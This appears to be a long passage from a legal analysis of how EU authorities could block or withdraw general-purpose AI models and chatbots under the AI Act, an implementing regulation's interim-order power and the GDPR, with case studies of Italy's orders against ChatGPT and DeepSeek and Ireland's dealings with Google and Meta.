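- The authority must state the exact grounds for its measure.
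- It must inform the company without delay, and explain how and by when it can challenge the measure.
- It must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before it acts.

One necessary change is to Article 18's reference to remedies under national law, because a model provider would challenge the Commission in the EU courts. Those courts can change the amount of a fine, but they can only rule on whether a request to withdraw a model was lawful.

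The 10 days make it hard for the Commission to act quickly. Suppose a developer launches its model on Tuesday 15 June 2027 and the Commission's evaluators finish their tests on Friday 18 June. Even if officials write to the developer that day, the period starts on the next working day and runs until 2 July. The Commission could request a withdrawal on Monday 5 July at the earliest, almost three weeks after the launch.

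Article 18 has an exception that lets the authority act before hearing the company in urgent cases involving health, safety or another public interest that the law protects. The authority must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. The exception would surely cover a model that was helping people make a nerve agent, but not a missing copyright policy.

The Commission can request a measure without opening formal proceedings. This saves time, but it gives the provider fewer express rights than it would have if it faced a fine. Before a fine, the provider receives preliminary findings, has at least 21 days to reply and can see the Commission's file. The Implementing Regulation gives no access to the file until those findings arrive, so a provider could be asked to withdraw its main product without having seen the evidence. The provider could still rely on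 the Charter, which gives everyone access to their own file, subject to confidentiality. It is odd that a fine comes with more procedural safeguards, since a large AI company would probably rather pay a moderate fine than lose the European market for its best model.

### Weights that anyone can download

A provider that offers a model only through an API can restrict, withdraw or recall it within hours. If the provider has published the weights, it can stop new downloads from its own page but cannot retrieve the copies already made. Users may have uploaded the same files elsewhere, and some will have made modified versions under new names.

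The provider also cannot always withdraw its permission to use the model. Many open models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants rights that the provider cannot revoke as long as users follow the licence's terms. A provider with a more restrictive licence could perhaps order users to stop, but it would need to find out who they are.

A provider might still formally comply with a recall under Article 93 even if thousands of copies of the model kept running. Both EU definitions describe a recall by its *aim*, so a provider that published a notice asking everyone to delete the model could argue that it had carried out a recall. The Commission could hardly fine the provider for failing to delete copies it could not reach, because Article 101 requires intention or negligence.

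To have more effect, the Commission would need to reach the websites that host the files, but Article 93 mentions only providers. A site that stores somebody else's unmodified model did not develop it, so it is normally not the provider. Perez found no rule addressed to model download hubs in any of the forty instruments. The law on AI systems is broader. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), authorities dealing with a system can in some circumstances ask online services or other third parties to restrict access to it. The European Union's Market Surveillance Regulation also obliges online services to cooperate over dangerous products sold through them, but the AI Act applies that regulation to systems and only its Article 18 to models.

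The Commission could ask a hosting site to remove the files. A large platform with European customers would probably agree, which would make the model harder for ordinary users to find. Removal would do little to stop a determined attacker, who needs only one copy and may have downloaded it in the first hour.

The Commission could still fine the developer for releasing the model without properly assessing its risks under Article 55. A fine might deter other developers, but it would not undo the release of the weights. For open models, a power to stop a release therefore has to work before the weights go online, when the Commission's case under Article 93 is weakest.

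## Emergency orders that keep a model off the market

Article 93 probably does not cover a model that nobody in Europe uses yet, but Article 5(3) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 appears to provide the missing power. It lets the Commission order interim measures against a provider, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". Interim measures are provisional orders that keep things as they are during an investigation.

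Article 5(3) of the Commission's regulation is worded broadly enough to stop a launch. But that regulation can only fill in details of the AI Act, and the Act provides for provisional measures against AI systems, not models. So the Commission probably had no authority to adopt Article 5(3), and a company that defied an order might not be fined for the defiance itself.

### The conditions for an order

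The Commission has to show urgency, a risk of serious damage and a *prima facie* infringement of the Act, and it has to act before it opens formal proceedings.

A matter is urgent if the damage would occur before the ordinary procedure could end. A fixed launch date is strong evidence of urgency, especially if anyone will be able to download the model's weights.

The damage must threaten "health, safety requirements, or other grounds relating to the public interest" that the Act covers. The wording is odd because grounds are reasons, which cannot be damaged. The drafters seem to have joined two older texts. The requirements of urgency, serious damage and a prima facie finding match Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main procedural law on competition. The list of interests closely follows the part of Article 18 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation that defines when an authority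 may act before hearing a company.

The grounds for an emergency order are broad because the Act's aims include protecting fundamental rights, democracy and the environment. A model that could flood an election with forged recordings might qualify for an order, as might one that helps people make a nerve agent. Unlike in competition law, the damage doesn't have to be irreparable.

The evidence must point to an infringement as well as a danger. Article 5(3) does not require the infringement to cause the danger, so read literally, it would let the Commission block a model that helps people make nerve agents because its provider has no copyright policy. A court would be unlikely to accept that, since proportionality requires the order to suit the problem it addresses.

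The oddest condition is that the Commission can issue an order only "before opening proceedings" that may end in a fine. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. If it does, it apparently loses the power to issue an interim order over the same conduct. It is unclear whether an order issued earlier would remain in force. The regulation also sets no maximum length for an order and doesn't oblige the Commission to open proceedings afterwards, so a "provisional" order could in theory last for years. The Commission doesn't have to consult the AI Board before issuing an order, although it must do so even to test a model.

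### What the consultation changed

The Commission took comments on a draft from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The draft's emergency power, as described in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, has the same conditions as the final one. In the final version, the Commission raised the minimum time for answering preliminary findings from 14 days to 21 and dropped a statement that it could reopen closed cases "at any time".

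PPC Land (2026) wrote that the draft created no new substantive obligations, but also that it contained a power to "effectively pull a model off the market" before any formal finding. These two descriptions are hard to reconcile.

Uuk, writing for the Future of Life Institute, strongly supported the power and called interim measures indispensable to credible product safety law. He argued that failures in a model can spread quickly to the companies that build on it and to their customers. He also relied on the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a serious risk before scientists agree on its size. He wanted an explicit statement that the power covers models already on the market, and he opposed ending it when proceedings open, calling that cut-off "an arbitrary constraint".

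The technology industry association CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete the provision. Its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) argues that EU law grants such powers only over AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot extend them to models. It adds that an order against one model could disrupt many products built on it, and might be technically unworkable for open-source models. If the Commission kept the power, the association wanted it to guarantee providers a hearing and require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk.

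Neither side got its way. The Commission did not explain why, and the recitals of the final regulation give no reasons for the power. Recital 2 comes closest, but it mentions only the possibility to "request measures" before proceedings open, which describes Article 93, not an order. EU treaty law requires the Commission to state the reasons for its legal acts. The courts are lenient about this when an act lays down general rules, so the omission alone might not invalidate the power. But it leaves the Commission's lawyers without an official explanation of where the power comes from.

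Uuk makes a good case that the Commission should have this power, but his argument that it already does is much weaker. He writes that Article 5(3) "clarifies" that the Commission may act swiftly, which assumes that the Act already lets it. The precautionary principle doesn't give the Commission this power either, because it only guides how an authority uses the powers it has.

CCIA Europe's point about open-source models is right only after release. Before release, an order is about the only measure that could work for them. Article 94 of the Act (reproduced in Prighter's *Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model*) also weakens CCIA Europe's complaint about the missing hearing. It already gives model providers the rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, and the Commission cannot take those rights away by leaving them out of its own regulation.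 But Article 18 has an exception for urgent cases, and every order under Article 5(3) presupposes urgency, so many providers would get their hearing only after the order.

### The limits on implementing acts

CCIA Europe's main objection is that the Commission exceeded its mandate. Under Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a legislative act can empower the Commission to set uniform conditions for implementing it. To supplement a legislative act, the Commission must adopt a delegated act under Article 290. Essential elements, meaning the rules that embody the main political choices, belong in the legislative act itself.

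Neither of the regulation's two mandates suits an emergency order. *Article 92(6)*, in the European Commission's edition, concerns evaluations, but an order to keep a model off the market is not an evaluation, and Article 5(3) does not require an evaluation.

Article 101(6), also in the European Commission's edition, covers "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for proceedings" that may end in a fine. The emergency power fits this badly too, because it is available only before those proceedings open and is hard to describe as a safeguard for the company. Article 1 of the Implementing Regulation, which sets out its subject matter, lists only evaluations and fining proceedings.

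The Commission could reply that the power comes from Article 93, and that Article 5(3) only sets out an urgent procedure for using it. But the Commission's own edition of Article 93 contains no mandate for implementing acts. The layout of the new regulation also counts against this reply, because Article 5(2) already confirms that the Commission may use its existing powers, including Article 93, before it opens proceedings. If an interim order were only a fast Article 93 request, Article 5(3) would be unnecessary.

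A recital helps the Commission a little. The version at Springlex (2024) describes model providers' duties as enforceable "inter alia" through requests, which implies that there are other means. But fines are one of those means, so the phrase does not show that legislators had emergency orders in mind.

Two judgments show how strictly the Court of Justice might apply these limits. The first, *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (2012), concerned patrols at the EU's sea borders. The EU's border code allowed additional measures "governing surveillance", and the Council used this power to adopt rules that let border guards stop, board, search and seize ships. Parliament had not vetoed the rules when it had the chance, but it later sued, and the Court annulled them. According to the blog Migrants at Sea, the Court held that giving border guards enforcement powers involves political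 choices that the legislature must make. The Court also considered that such powers could interfere with people's fundamental rights so much that legislators had to be involved.

This is a difficult precedent for the Commission. The Council's mandate allowed it to *supplement* the border code, which is more than an implementing act may do today, and the Council still went too far. The Commission can rightly argue that keeping a product off sale is a milder interference than seizing a ship and the people on it, but an order could still keep a company's most important product of the year off the market, and the Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business.

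In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), the Court of Justice ruled for the Commission, which had reorganised EURES, a European network of employment services, and opened it to private agencies. Parliament complained that this added to the underlying law. Counsel's *European Parliament v European Commission* reports that the Court dismissed the case because the Commission's decision complied with the law's general aims and stayed within its implementing power.

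The Court applied the test generously, but the test is strict. An implementing act may provide further detail, but it may not supplement or amend the legislative act, even in its non-essential elements. So the Commission could persuade a court that emergency orders are not "essential" and still lose. The EURES mandate was also much wider, since it covered measures for implementing the whole regulation, while Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act each cover one procedure.

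### The Belfast camera shop

The best precedent for the Commission is the Court of Justice's *Camera Care v Commission* (1980). Camera Care, a Belfast company that sold and repaired professional photographic equipment, complained to the Commission in June 1979 that the Swedish camera maker Hasselblad had cut off its supplies, and asked for an order that Hasselblad resume them during the investigation. The Commission replied that it had no legal basis for such an order because Regulation 17, the competition law of the time, did not mention interim measures.

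The Court disagreed. Regulation 17 let the Commission order companies to end an infringement. The Court reasoned that this power could become "ineffectual or even illusory" if a company did irreparable damage before the final decision. The power to make a final order therefore included the power to take any interim measures indispensable to protecting that power.

The Court required the case to be urgent and the measure to avert serious and irreparable damage to the party asking for it or a situation "intolerable for the public interest". The measure also had to be temporary, preserve the existing situation and go no further than necessary. The Commission had to respect the companies' procedural rights and issue the order in a form they could challenge in court.

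If the AI Act contains a similar unwritten power, Article 5(3) might still be valid, since it would only describe how the Commission uses that power. An order against a launch would also be conservatory in the ordinary sense, because it would keep the model unreleased.

But the analogy fails because the two interim orders would protect different final decisions. In *Camera Care*, the Commission could eventually order Hasselblad to resume supplies, and that order would have been useless to a shop that had already closed. Article 5(3) concerns the period before proceedings that can end only in a fine. The Commission can fine a company just as effectively after a reckless launch, so it doesn't need to prevent the launch to preserve that power.

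The Commission would do better to rely on Article 93 here. It could argue that a request to withdraw a model is pointless if thousands of people have already downloaded the weights, so it must be able to act earlier. This argument is fairly strong in practical terms, but the Court in *Camera Care* derived the interim power from a power to take binding decisions, whereas Article 93 provides for requests. A fine for non-compliance makes those requests more than recommendations, but inferring an unwritten power to ban a model from that would be a large step.

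### Powers that legislators wrote themselves

EU legislators have since written interim powers into Regulation 1/2003, which replaced Regulation 17, and into the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, instead of relying on *Camera Care*.

| Power | Damage that must threaten | When the Commission may act | Must the order have an end date? | Maximum fine for defying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
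| Regulation 1/2003, Article 8 | Serious and irreparable damage to competition | No stage specified | Yes | 10% of turnover |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 24 | Serious and irreparable damage to business users or end users | After proceedings open | Yes | 10% of turnover |
| Digital Services Act, Article 70 | Serious damage to users | During proceedings | Yes | 6% of turnover |
| Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, Article 5(3) | Serious damage to health, safety or another public interest | Before proceedings open | No | None stated |

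The power over models is the only one in the table that legislators did not adopt, and it has the fewest limits. Legislators wrote such powers into the two technology laws they adopted in 2022, so they could have written one for models in 2024.

The Digital Omnibus makes this harder to explain as an oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the AI Office express powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model. These include inspections, binding orders and corrective measures under Article 16(3) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, such as preventing a product from being made available. A company that disobeys risks a fine and daily penalty payments. Legislators left only smaller matters, such as access to the file and limitation periods, to implementing acts.

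Twelve days after the presidents of Parliament and the Council signed that law, the Commission, acting alone, adopted a comparable power over models. A court could easily conclude that the legislators had considered the matter and granted the power only over systems.

The express powers may still be useful to the Commission. If a company's new chatbot broke the rules for AI systems, the AI Office would have a much stronger legal basis for acting against the chatbot. But an order against the chatbot would not cover the underlying model, so the company could still sell API access to the model or publish its weights.

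The Commission has been cautious about imposing interim measures even where it has an express power to do so. Vesterdorf (2019) wrote in *Revival of Commission Interim Measures?* that the Commission had imposed none in competition cases since 2001. It then imposed them on the chipmaker Broadcom in October 2019.

Meta's dispute over WhatsApp is a recent example of this procedure. From 15 January 2026, Meta's terms barred rival general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's service for businesses, while its own assistant, Meta AI, remained. The Commission had opened a competition investigation the month before. On 9 February it sent Meta its preliminary objections and announced that it intended to order interim measures, but it had to let Meta reply first. In March, Meta offered to let rivals back in for a year if they paid a fee.

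The Commission took about two months from opening the case to issue a formal warning, even though nobody disputes the power it was using, and by then the ban had been in force for more than three weeks. The warning had some effect, since Meta changed its position. The Commission might hope that threatening to use Article 5(3) would have a similar effect, but the threat would be less persuasive if the company's lawyers thought the power was invalid.

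### Duties that an unreleased model can breach

Even if Article 5(3) were valid, it would require an infringement, and most of the Act's duties for models take effect at release. For example, a company that has not published its training summary does not breach that duty until the model goes on the market.

The clearest duty before release is notification. A company that misses the deadline infringes Article 52, whether or not it has released the model. That would satisfy the requirement of an infringement, but late notification is a poor reason for a ban, because filing the notice ends the infringement without removing any danger the model poses.

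False or incomplete answers to an information request are a more promising basis for an emergency order. If a company that already sells one model in the EU hides bad test results for its next one, the infringement is directly linked to the danger. The Commission may struggle to discover this before release unless an employee or outside tester reports it.

The Article 55 duty to assess and reduce systemic risks fits the purpose best. If this duty applies during training, as the Commission holds, a company is already in breach when it prepares to publish a model's weights without testing whether the model helps with biological weapons. On the narrower reading of the Act, the company has no such duty until release.

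The Commission might also argue that a launch *would* infringe Article 55. Article 5(3) does not clearly allow an order on that basis, because it requires a finding of an actual infringement, not a threatened one. Its reference to "preventing" a model from being made available suggests that the drafters wanted to allow action in advance. But "making available" includes every later supply as well as the first, so the phrase could also describe an order that stops sales to new customers of a model already on the market.

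### Defying an order

An interim order is a Commission decision, so it binds the company that receives it, but the AI Act does not clearly penalize a company for ignoring one. Article 101 lists four grounds for a fine, and defying an interim order is not among them. Under *Könecke*, the Commission cannot add a ground itself.

None of the ways around this is very satisfactory. The Commission could fine the company for the original infringement and treat the defiance as making it more serious, but only if it can eventually prove the infringement. A *prima facie* case would not be enough.

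The Commission could also issue an Article 93 request alongside the emergency order and fine the company for ignoring the request. But the request has its own legal problems if the model is unreleased, and the Commission hardly needs the order if the model is already on the market.

A third possibility is the duty to cooperate in Article 53(3). A company that ignored an order could infringe that duty, and the Commission can fine companies for infringing the Act. But this argument is circular, because the duty applies only when the Commission is using its powers under the Act, and the company would dispute that those powers include issuing the order.

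Most large companies would probably obey anyway, at least while they challenged the order, for the same commercial reasons they would comply with an Article 93 request. Courts also presume that an EU decision is lawful until they annul it. A small developer outside Europe that wanted to publish weights would have much less to lose by disobeying.

### An order three weeks before launch

The developer from the earlier examples plans to launch its model on Tuesday 15 June 2027 and publish the weights. On Monday 24 May, an outside tester warns the AI Office that simple tricks defeat the safeguards and that the model then gives detailed help with a nerve agent.

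The danger is serious, and the planned release of the weights makes the matter urgent. Whether there is an infringement depends on Article 55. If the developer ignored the tester's results, the Commission has a good *prima facie* case on its own reading of the Act. If the developer tested the model carefully and reached a different but defensible conclusion, the case is weaker, because the Act sets no figure for acceptable risk.

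The Commission would be unwise to skip the hearing. If it writes to the developer on the day of the warning, the minimum of 10 working days ends on 7 June, and it can issue the order on 8 June, a week before the launch. The last safe day to write is Friday 28 May, which would leave Monday 14 June for the decision. If the warning came later, the Commission could rely on the exception for urgency, issue the order at once and hear the developer afterwards. These dates ignore public holidays.

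The developer's past sales in the EU also matter. If it already sells other models with systemic risk there, it is a provider with duties under Article 55, though it can still argue that those duties don't cover the new model. If it has never sold anything in Europe, it can argue that it is not a provider, and Article 5(3) allows orders only "against a provider". If twelve European banks are already using the model, both arguments largely fail. The Commission could then also use Article 93, where its legal position is much stronger.

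A cautious Commission would probably combine its tools. It could tell the developer that it was considering an order, invite the developer to postpone the launch, and ask for the test results under Article 91. If the developer refused, the Commission would have to decide whether to issue the order and risk losing in court over a power it had never used.

### Challenging the order in court

The developer would have two months and ten days after receiving the order to ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul it. In the same case, the developer could use Article 277 of the Treaty to argue that Article 5(3) is itself invalid, even though the deadline for Parliament or a member state to bring a direct challenge to the regulation passed in mid-October 2026. If that argument succeeded, the court would annul the order without having to decide how dangerous the model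 was.

That would suit the developer, because the courts defer to the Commission on complex assessments. According to the headnotes on BAILII, the court in *La Cinq*, a competition case about interim measures, limited its review of such assessments to procedure, reasons, accuracy of the facts, manifest error and misuse of powers. It added that procedural rights matter more where the Commission has such latitude. The courts also decide for themselves whether the Commission had the power to act. A developer would do better to attack the legal basis or a missing hearing than to dispute the Commission's assessment of nerve-agent risks.

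An annulment action usually takes years, so the developer would also ask the court to suspend the order in the meantime. *International Business Machines Corporation v Commission of The European Communities* (1981), an early Court of Justice ruling in IBM's dispute with the Commission, requires the developer to show urgency and a *prima facie* case. The judge then weighs the company's interests against the public's.

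The developer should have little difficulty showing a *prima facie* case on Article 5(3), given the doubts about the mandate. Urgency would be harder to show. Under *Autexpo v Commission* (Court of Justice, 1987), the applicant must need the suspension to avoid serious and irreparable damage to itself. Judges do not normally treat lost revenue as irreparable, because money can compensate for it later, unless the loss threatens the company's survival or permanently changes its market position. An AI developer could argue that a model loses much of its value within months, as competitors release better ones. This argument might succeed for a start-up with a single model, but probably not for a company with several successful products.

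The balance of interests also favours the Commission if the alleged danger is grave. If the court suspended the order, the developer could publish the weights, and a later judgment for the Commission could not undo the release. Refusing suspension would delay the developer and cost it money. Few judges would suspend the order if the Commission alleged that the model could help someone make a nerve agent, even if they suspected that the order was unlawful.

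Companies sometimes win at this stage. In July 2001, the Commission ordered IMS Health, which sold data on medicine sales, to let competitors license its copyrighted way of dividing Germany into sales areas. In *IMS Health Inc. v Commission of the European Communities* (2001), Bo Vesterdorf, president of the Court of First Instance, immediately suspended the order until he could rule more fully on suspension, even though the order was itself provisional. Vesterdorf, who later wrote about the Commission's long reluctance to use its power to issue interim orders, extended the suspension in October 2001 until the final judgment.

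The Commission had ordered IMS to change an existing situation by giving rivals access to its property. This gave IMS an advantage that an AI developer would lack, because an order against a launch preserves the existing situation. The case also shows how much can depend on the first hearing, since the Commission withdrew its decision in 2003 and the court never ruled on whether the decision had been lawful.

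## Blocking a release under data protection and product law

Most people use a model through a product such as a chatbot, and authorities can act against the product even when their powers over the model are doubtful. The AI Act lets the AI Office order a company to keep its own chatbot off the market. National privacy regulators can do much the same under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They have interrupted or delayed several well-known AI services because of concerns about personal data, not because a model was dangerous.

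### The AI Office as sole supervisor

Article 75 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gave the AI Office powers over AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made the Office the only supervisor of these systems under the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the change to 2 August 2026.

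OpenAI develops both ChatGPT and the models inside it, so the AI Office supervises ChatGPT. If a start-up in Lisbon builds a tutoring app on an OpenAI model, the Portuguese authorities supervise the app. The Office also supervises any AI system that is part of a very large online platform or search engine (one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU), whoever made the model.

National authorities keep some systems even where one company made both the system and the model:

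- systems related to products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply
- certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions
- systems for the administration of justice

For everything else, exclusivity reduces the number of authorities that can stop a chatbot under the AI Act from more than 27 to one. A Spanish authority that suspects that ChatGPT breaches the Act must ask the AI Office to investigate, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The Spanish authority still supervises a Spanish company that only uses ChatGPT. If it is investigating a high-risk system and cannot get information about the underlying model, it can ask the Office for help. Under the amended Article 75 (*Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems and Mutual Assistance*, reproduced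 on euaiact.com), the Office then has 30 days to supply whatever information it considers relevant.

Before the change, Christoph warned that these extra systems would add to the strain on a small office. Legislators responded by requiring "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money still depends on the annual budget. The Office can also recover its costs from companies that break the rules.

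### Orders against a chatbot

The AI Office's powers over these systems come largely from two articles of the Market Surveillance Regulation (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2024). Article 14(4) lets an authority inspect premises unannounced, obtain a product under a false identity and reverse-engineer it. Article 16(3) lets it require a company to take corrective action, including destroying the product, making it inoperable or "preventing the product from being made available on the market".

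If the company doesn't comply, or the risk persists, the authority can prohibit the product itself, a power missing from Article 93.

The Office can also set conditions that a company must meet before supplying a system, but only if the system is dangerous in certain circumstances or for certain users. For example, it might require age checks before a company opens a chatbot to teenagers.

The Office can impose daily penalty payments of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily income or turnover for ignoring an order, and it can fine a company for breaking a binding commitment. It has no clear power to do either for models.

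The inspections may even help the Office supervise models. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and, if necessary, call on the police. They may use what they find only for the purposes of the AI Act, which include enforcing the duties for models. An inspection of a chatbot could therefore produce evidence about the model that a request under Article 91 or 92 would not. The company would object if the inspection was only a pretext. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive.

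It is less clear whether the Office can act before a company has supplied the system to anyone in the EU. The words "preventing" and "prior conditions" suggest that it can. Product law also allows goods to be stopped before they go on sale, since border authorities must suspend the release of imports that appear unsafe or non-compliant. But border authorities cannot hold a chatbot that is delivered over the internet.

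A developer could argue, as with models, that it is not yet a provider. The Office would have a stronger response than under Article 93, because Parliament and the Council themselves adopted the power to prevent supply.

### Grounds for stopping a chatbot

The Office's main difficulty is finding a breach, because the Act imposes few duties on the provider of an ordinary chatbot. The provider must tell people that they are dealing with an AI and mark generated content as artificial. The much longer list of duties for high-risk systems doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and a general chatbot will often fall outside it.

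One exception took effect on 2 December 2026, when the Act began banning companies from placing on the market AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans cover systems intended to generate such material, and general image generators if that output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

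It is illegal to launch a system that can readily cause either of these two harms unless its safeguards are good enough. The company first judges this itself and needs nobody's approval, but the AI Office can disagree and order it to stop. The Act contains no similar ban on launching a chatbot that helps people make nerve agents.

The Office might instead argue that the chatbot is dangerous, whether or not its provider has broken a rule. Article 16 of the Market Surveillance Regulation covers products liable to harm the health or safety of *users*, as well as products that do not conform to the law. That would include a chatbot that gives its users dangerous medical advice. The provision fits less well if a chatbot helps an attacker make a nerve agent, because the victims would be people other than the user.

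Article 19 of the same regulation is more promising. It requires authorities to prohibit, withdraw or recall products that present a serious risk, and doesn't limit that risk to users. But the provision granting the AI Office its powers refers to Articles 14(4) and 16(3), not Article 19. The Office would have to rely on a recital stating that it should have "all of the powers and responsibilities" of a market surveillance authority, or on the reference in Article 14(4) to a risk that persists. Both arguments are reasonable, and better than any the Commission has for an unreleased model, but no court has tested them.

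Even a successful order would stop only the chatbot, not the model underneath.

### The check before sale that survived

The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have let the Commission itself check some of these systems before sale. The final law keeps the checks but assigns them to notified bodies, which the provider pays directly. Because the Commission delegates the work and can withdraw the delegation, a provider presumably can't shop around for a lenient assessor the way it can for most other assessments.

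The checks apply almost exclusively to biometric systems, which identify people remotely, sort them into categories by their biometric data, or recognise emotions. A company that builds a general chatbot on its own model will not need a certificate, however capable the model is.

### Bans on using personal data

The AI Office's exclusive authority covers only the AI Act. The amended Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR unaffected, so data protection authorities can still act against the same chatbot.

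The GDPR applies to a chatbot in at least two ways. Developers train models on text that contains facts about real people, and users type in more personal information. Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR lets an authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". A chatbot can hardly answer anyone without processing their messages and account details, so a ban on processing would effectively ban the service.

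This power can apply earlier than most powers in the AI Act. Training a model on personal data counts as processing under the GDPR, so an authority can act against a developer established in the EU long before a release. The GDPR applies to a developer with no EU establishment mainly if the developer offers services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour, so an authority may have no power over that developer's unreleased model.

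The GDPR also has something like a standstill. A company planning high-risk processing must first assess its effects on people. If the assessment shows a high risk that the company can't reduce, it must consult the regulator before starting. The regulator has eight weeks to give advice, extendable to 14, and can ban the processing. Companies can avoid this consultation by concluding that their safeguards are sufficient.

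If a company has its main establishment in an EU country, the data protection authority in that country normally leads on cross-border cases. For Google and Meta, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

Article 66 of the GDPR lets other authorities immediately adopt provisional measures when they see an urgent need to protect people's rights. These measures apply on the authority's own territory for up to three months. The authority can also ask the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, for an urgent binding decision (GDPR.eu, *Art. 66 GDPR Urgency procedure*). The Board decides within two weeks by simple majority (rgpd.com, *Article 66 urgency procedure*).

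Norway, which also applies the GDPR, used this procedure against Meta in 2023. It banned certain personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram for three months, and in October the Board told the Irish DPC to impose a ban throughout the European Economic Area. A single national authority can therefore start a process that ends in a ban across Europe, although that case did not involve AI models.

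### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first in Europe to stop a major chatbot. On 20 March 2023, a data breach showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante did not need Article 66 to do this because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so no other authority was in the lead.

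The order objected, among other things, to the lack of a legal basis for collecting training data. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), which later fined the company, also recounts the order's objections that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people and had no age check, so children could see unsuitable answers. The concern about children is the closest the order came to addressing the safety of the model's output.

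OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT for users in Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's IRIS Legal Observations reported. OpenAI met the Garante by video on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante agreed in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) to suspend the ban if OpenAI met seven conditions by the end of the month. These included a clearer privacy notice, tools for objecting to the use of personal data and for correcting errors, and an age gate. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

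A court in Rome suspended the Garante's later fine of €15 million in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) explains that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. The Irish DPC had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine, and the court held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland.

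Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga criticised this reasoning in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026). According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, they argue that a foreign company can launch without an EU establishment, set one up when enforcement becomes serious, and have every pending case moved to the authority it prefers. It is also unclear whether the Irish authority can act on what the company did before it had an EU establishment, so possibly no authority can.

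That is a serious problem for fines but a smaller one for blocking a launch. The 2023 ban worked within days, when OpenAI clearly had no EU establishment, and the judgment annulled only the later decision. The court also recognised urgent measures under Article 66 as an exception, so the Garante could still temporarily ban a company based in Dublin.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had even less time to respond. The Garante asked it for information on 28 January 2025, days after its chatbot had become popular worldwide. DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the Italian app stores and was not subject to the GDPR. The Garante found this reply entirely unsatisfactory, according to its press release *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), and banned the processing of Italian users' data on 30 January.

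The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) notes that registered users in Italy could still log in through the website. The authority found that DeepSeek had failed to cooperate, had published its privacy policy only in English, had stored data in China without the necessary safeguards and had not appointed an EU representative. It called the ban "definitive", but also urgent and subject to the investigation's later findings.

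The Garante's order covered the DeepSeek service, not the model. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January under a permissive licence, so people in Italy could run R1 on their own computers or use it through another company. Neither option sent their data to DeepSeek, which removed much of the privacy concern. Banning DeepSeek's app would have done little to prevent an attacker from using R1.

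### Ireland's talks with Google and Meta

Ireland's DPC delayed two launches without issuing a ban. In June 2023 Google told the DPC that its chatbot, Bard, would launch in the EU that week. The DPC replied publicly that it had received no detailed briefing and had not seen Google's assessment of the data protection risks. Google postponed the launch and released Bard in the EU on 13 July, with more information and controls for users. It also agreed to report back to the DPC after three months.

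The DPC therefore delayed Bard's EU release by about a month. Bard had been available in the United States since March, and Google left the EU out when it extended the service to 180 countries in May, so the rest of the delay was Google's decision.

Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, took longer to arrive, but the regulator's part in the delay is harder to measure. Meta planned to start training its models on European adults' public posts on 26 June 2024. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries and asked the authorities to use the urgency procedure. On 14 June, Meta paused the plan at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). It also held back the assistant, saying that without local data it could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience".

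Meta launched a more limited version of its Meta AI assistant in the EU in March 2025, before it had trained its models on European users' posts. This suggests that the data was not essential and that Meta could have launched earlier. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had asked Meta to postpone only the training. The nine-month delay suggests that regulators can change a company's plans, but it is weak evidence that the DPC blocked Meta AI.

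Companies have good reason to take such requests seriously. In August 2024 the DPC went to the Irish High Court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train its Grok chatbot. X agreed within days to suspend the practice, though Grok remained available.

### Using privacy law against a dangerous model

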